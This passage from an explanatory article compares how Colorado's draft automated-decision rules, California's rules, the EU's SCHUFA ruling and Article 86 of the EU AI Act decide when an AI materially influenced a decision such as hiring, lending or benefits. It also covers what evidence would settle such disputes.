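In one example in the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The state still presumes that the score materially influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

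The manager who only looked at the list might have chosen the same person after reading every file, and then the AI would have changed nothing. The careful manager might have been swayed by the score without noticing. The rule therefore tests how people reached the decision rather than how much the AI changed it. This is practical because an employer can record a review far more easily than it can prove what would have happened without the score.

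Staney also lists evidence that the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary for an independent review, and the authority and expertise to do it. This partly answers Elish's worry, because an employer who gives a recruiter 10 seconds per candidate would have trouble using the recruiter's signature as a defence. But enough time is necessary for an independent review and doesn't prove that one took place, since someone can spend 20 minutes on a file and still copy the score.

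As of December 3, the rules were not final and the status of a lawsuit was unclear. *Colorado Workplace Compliance News Resources*, a guide from the compliance company KPA, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the 2024 law on April 27, 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued and the U.S. Justice Department filed a complaint. In KPA's view, the order no longer has an immediate practical effect, because the legislature has replaced that law. Staney writes that enforcement is still on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's case. If Staney is right, the new duties could begin on January 1 before the only official who can enforce them is allowed to.

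### Describing the AI's role in words

A rejected applicant in Colorado will get a description of the AI's role, not a percentage. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives examples. A landlord might write that an automated system was the "sole basis" for a deposit. An organisation that gives home buyers grants toward closing costs might write that an employee reviewed the system's decision. An employer might write that the AI's score was "equally weighted" with interviewers' scores.

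Even an accurate description can mislead. Suppose an employer averages an AI score and an interview score:

| | AI score | Interview score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 9 | 7 | 8.0 |
| Second candidate | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

If a hiring process gives equal weight to an interview score and an AI's score, the two may still have unequal influence. When interviewers give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8 while the AI's scores run from 1 to 10, the AI's scores will determine most of the rankings, and one candidate can get the job even though the interviewers preferred another. A rejected candidate would learn more from being told whether the interview score alone would have produced a different result than from being told the weights.

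If a person asks for a human review, the August draft bars automated tools from assisting with it, and Staney reports that the adopted rules do too. Such a review resembles counterfactual removal for a single decision, but it can change more than the AI's involvement, because the draft calls for a new reviewer where feasible, who may also see new evidence. A reversal could therefore mean that the AI misled the first officer, that the second officer is more lenient or that the claimant sent in a missing document.

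The draft would also require the deployer to keep a record of each such review, including who carried it out, when, what evidence they had, whether they overrode the output and why. The law itself requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. Neither specifically requires an officer to write down a first judgement when she originally decides a claim, though the presumption gives her agency a reason to ask for one.

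### Tools that only summarise or draft

Colorado's law does not cover a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Organisations therefore do not have to send notices about software that only organises a file. But the exclusion may also leave out tools with a large effect, such as the one that produced the summaries in the study of product reviews.

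Much depends on the word "solely". Elsewhere, the law exempts the use of a tool to summarise information only if the tool produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The August proposals define an inference as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A summary that quotes the resignation letter would probably be exempt, but one that adds that the claimant "appears to have left voluntarily" contains a characterisation that may decide an unemployment claim. It would be hard to describe a tool like Nevada's, which produces a complete draft ruling, as merely drafting.

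A summary can also be selective without characterising anything. If it lists the employer's three complaints but omits the claimant's reply, every sentence may still be objective. The exclusion then seems to apply, even though the omission could change the decision.

The law also excludes general question-answering chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for decisions of this kind, provided their usage policies forbid such decisions. An officer who breaks such a policy by consulting a chatbot on her phone might therefore influence a claimant's case with a tool that the law does not count as automated decision-making technology.

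### Dividing fault between companies

If someone sues in Colorado over unlawful discrimination in a decision that an AI materially influenced, the court must divide responsibility between deployers and developers according to their relative fault. This may produce percentages, but they would measure fault, not causal contribution.

Suppose a hiring model marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which disadvantages women who have taken time off to have children. In one version, the developer knew this and said nothing. In another, it warned employers not to use the model for such applicants, and the employer ignored the warning. The model has the same effect on the rejections in both versions, so any measure of its contribution would give the same result. But most of the fault lies with the developer in the first version and with the employer in the second.

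The law limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. It also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions onto the other party, such as a large software company's customers. An exception protects developers from liability for unintended uses, and either side can take out insurance.

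The AI receives no share of the fault. Under the law, a deployer's use of automated technology is no defence to any obligation or liability. Even if an agency proved that the AI's contribution to a discriminatory refusal was 100%, the agency would still be accountable for choosing and using the AI.

### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, that the rules apply only if a technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This means that a business uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

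An AI could have a large effect on decisions and still fall outside these rules. If the officer worked for a California lender, she would count as involved because she reads the files and can overrule the AI, so the rules would not cover it even though it changes 12 of every 100 decisions she makes. If she signed everything instead, she would not count as involved, and the rules would cover the AI even if its recommendations always matched what a careful officer would have decided.

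Colorado's Standard 2 resembles this test, since it also looks for independent analysis, understanding and authority, but Colorado presumes that the AI mattered unless the deployer proves otherwise. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds and, unlike Colorado's, do not cover insurance or public benefits.

### Europe

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a credit score can itself be a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the court applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and the agency declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made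 the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. It also found that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

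The finding about refusals is a kind of agreement rate, so it could also be high for a lender that had already decided, as the officer had on 40 of her 46 matching refusals. Evidence of what lenders decide before they see a score would help to distinguish such a lender from a bank that requests a score because it has no view of its own.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach in Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including decisions about eligibility for public benefits. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. But the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory or narrow procedural work and do not materially influence the outcome, so European regulators will face some of the same arguments as Colorado's.

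The right was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, postpones the rules that classify and govern these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on that classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

The laws differ in what triggers a duty and what evidence would settle a dispute:

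| Law | What triggers the duty | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2026 law | An output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | What the reviewer examined, with how much time and authority |
| California's rules | A business uses an output without human involvement | Whether the reviewer understood the output, analysed it and could change the decision |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | Someone draws strongly on an automated score | How often a poor score leads to refusal, and what lenders decide without it |
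| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant adverse decision relies on a high-risk system | Records of how the AI's output entered the decision |

None of them sets a percentage. If a legislature wanted duties to apply when an AI contributed more than half of a decision, it would also have to specify how to measure the contribution. In the running example, the AI changed 12% of the decisions, but its share is 60% by entropy and 64% by the Shapley value with a coin toss as the baseline. If the law left the measure open, whether the duties applied could depend on which formula an agency's lawyers chose.

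The logs required by the AI Act will supply only part of the evidence. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Such a log could record what the model recommended but not whether the officer then opened the resignation letter, and it may be deleted after six months.
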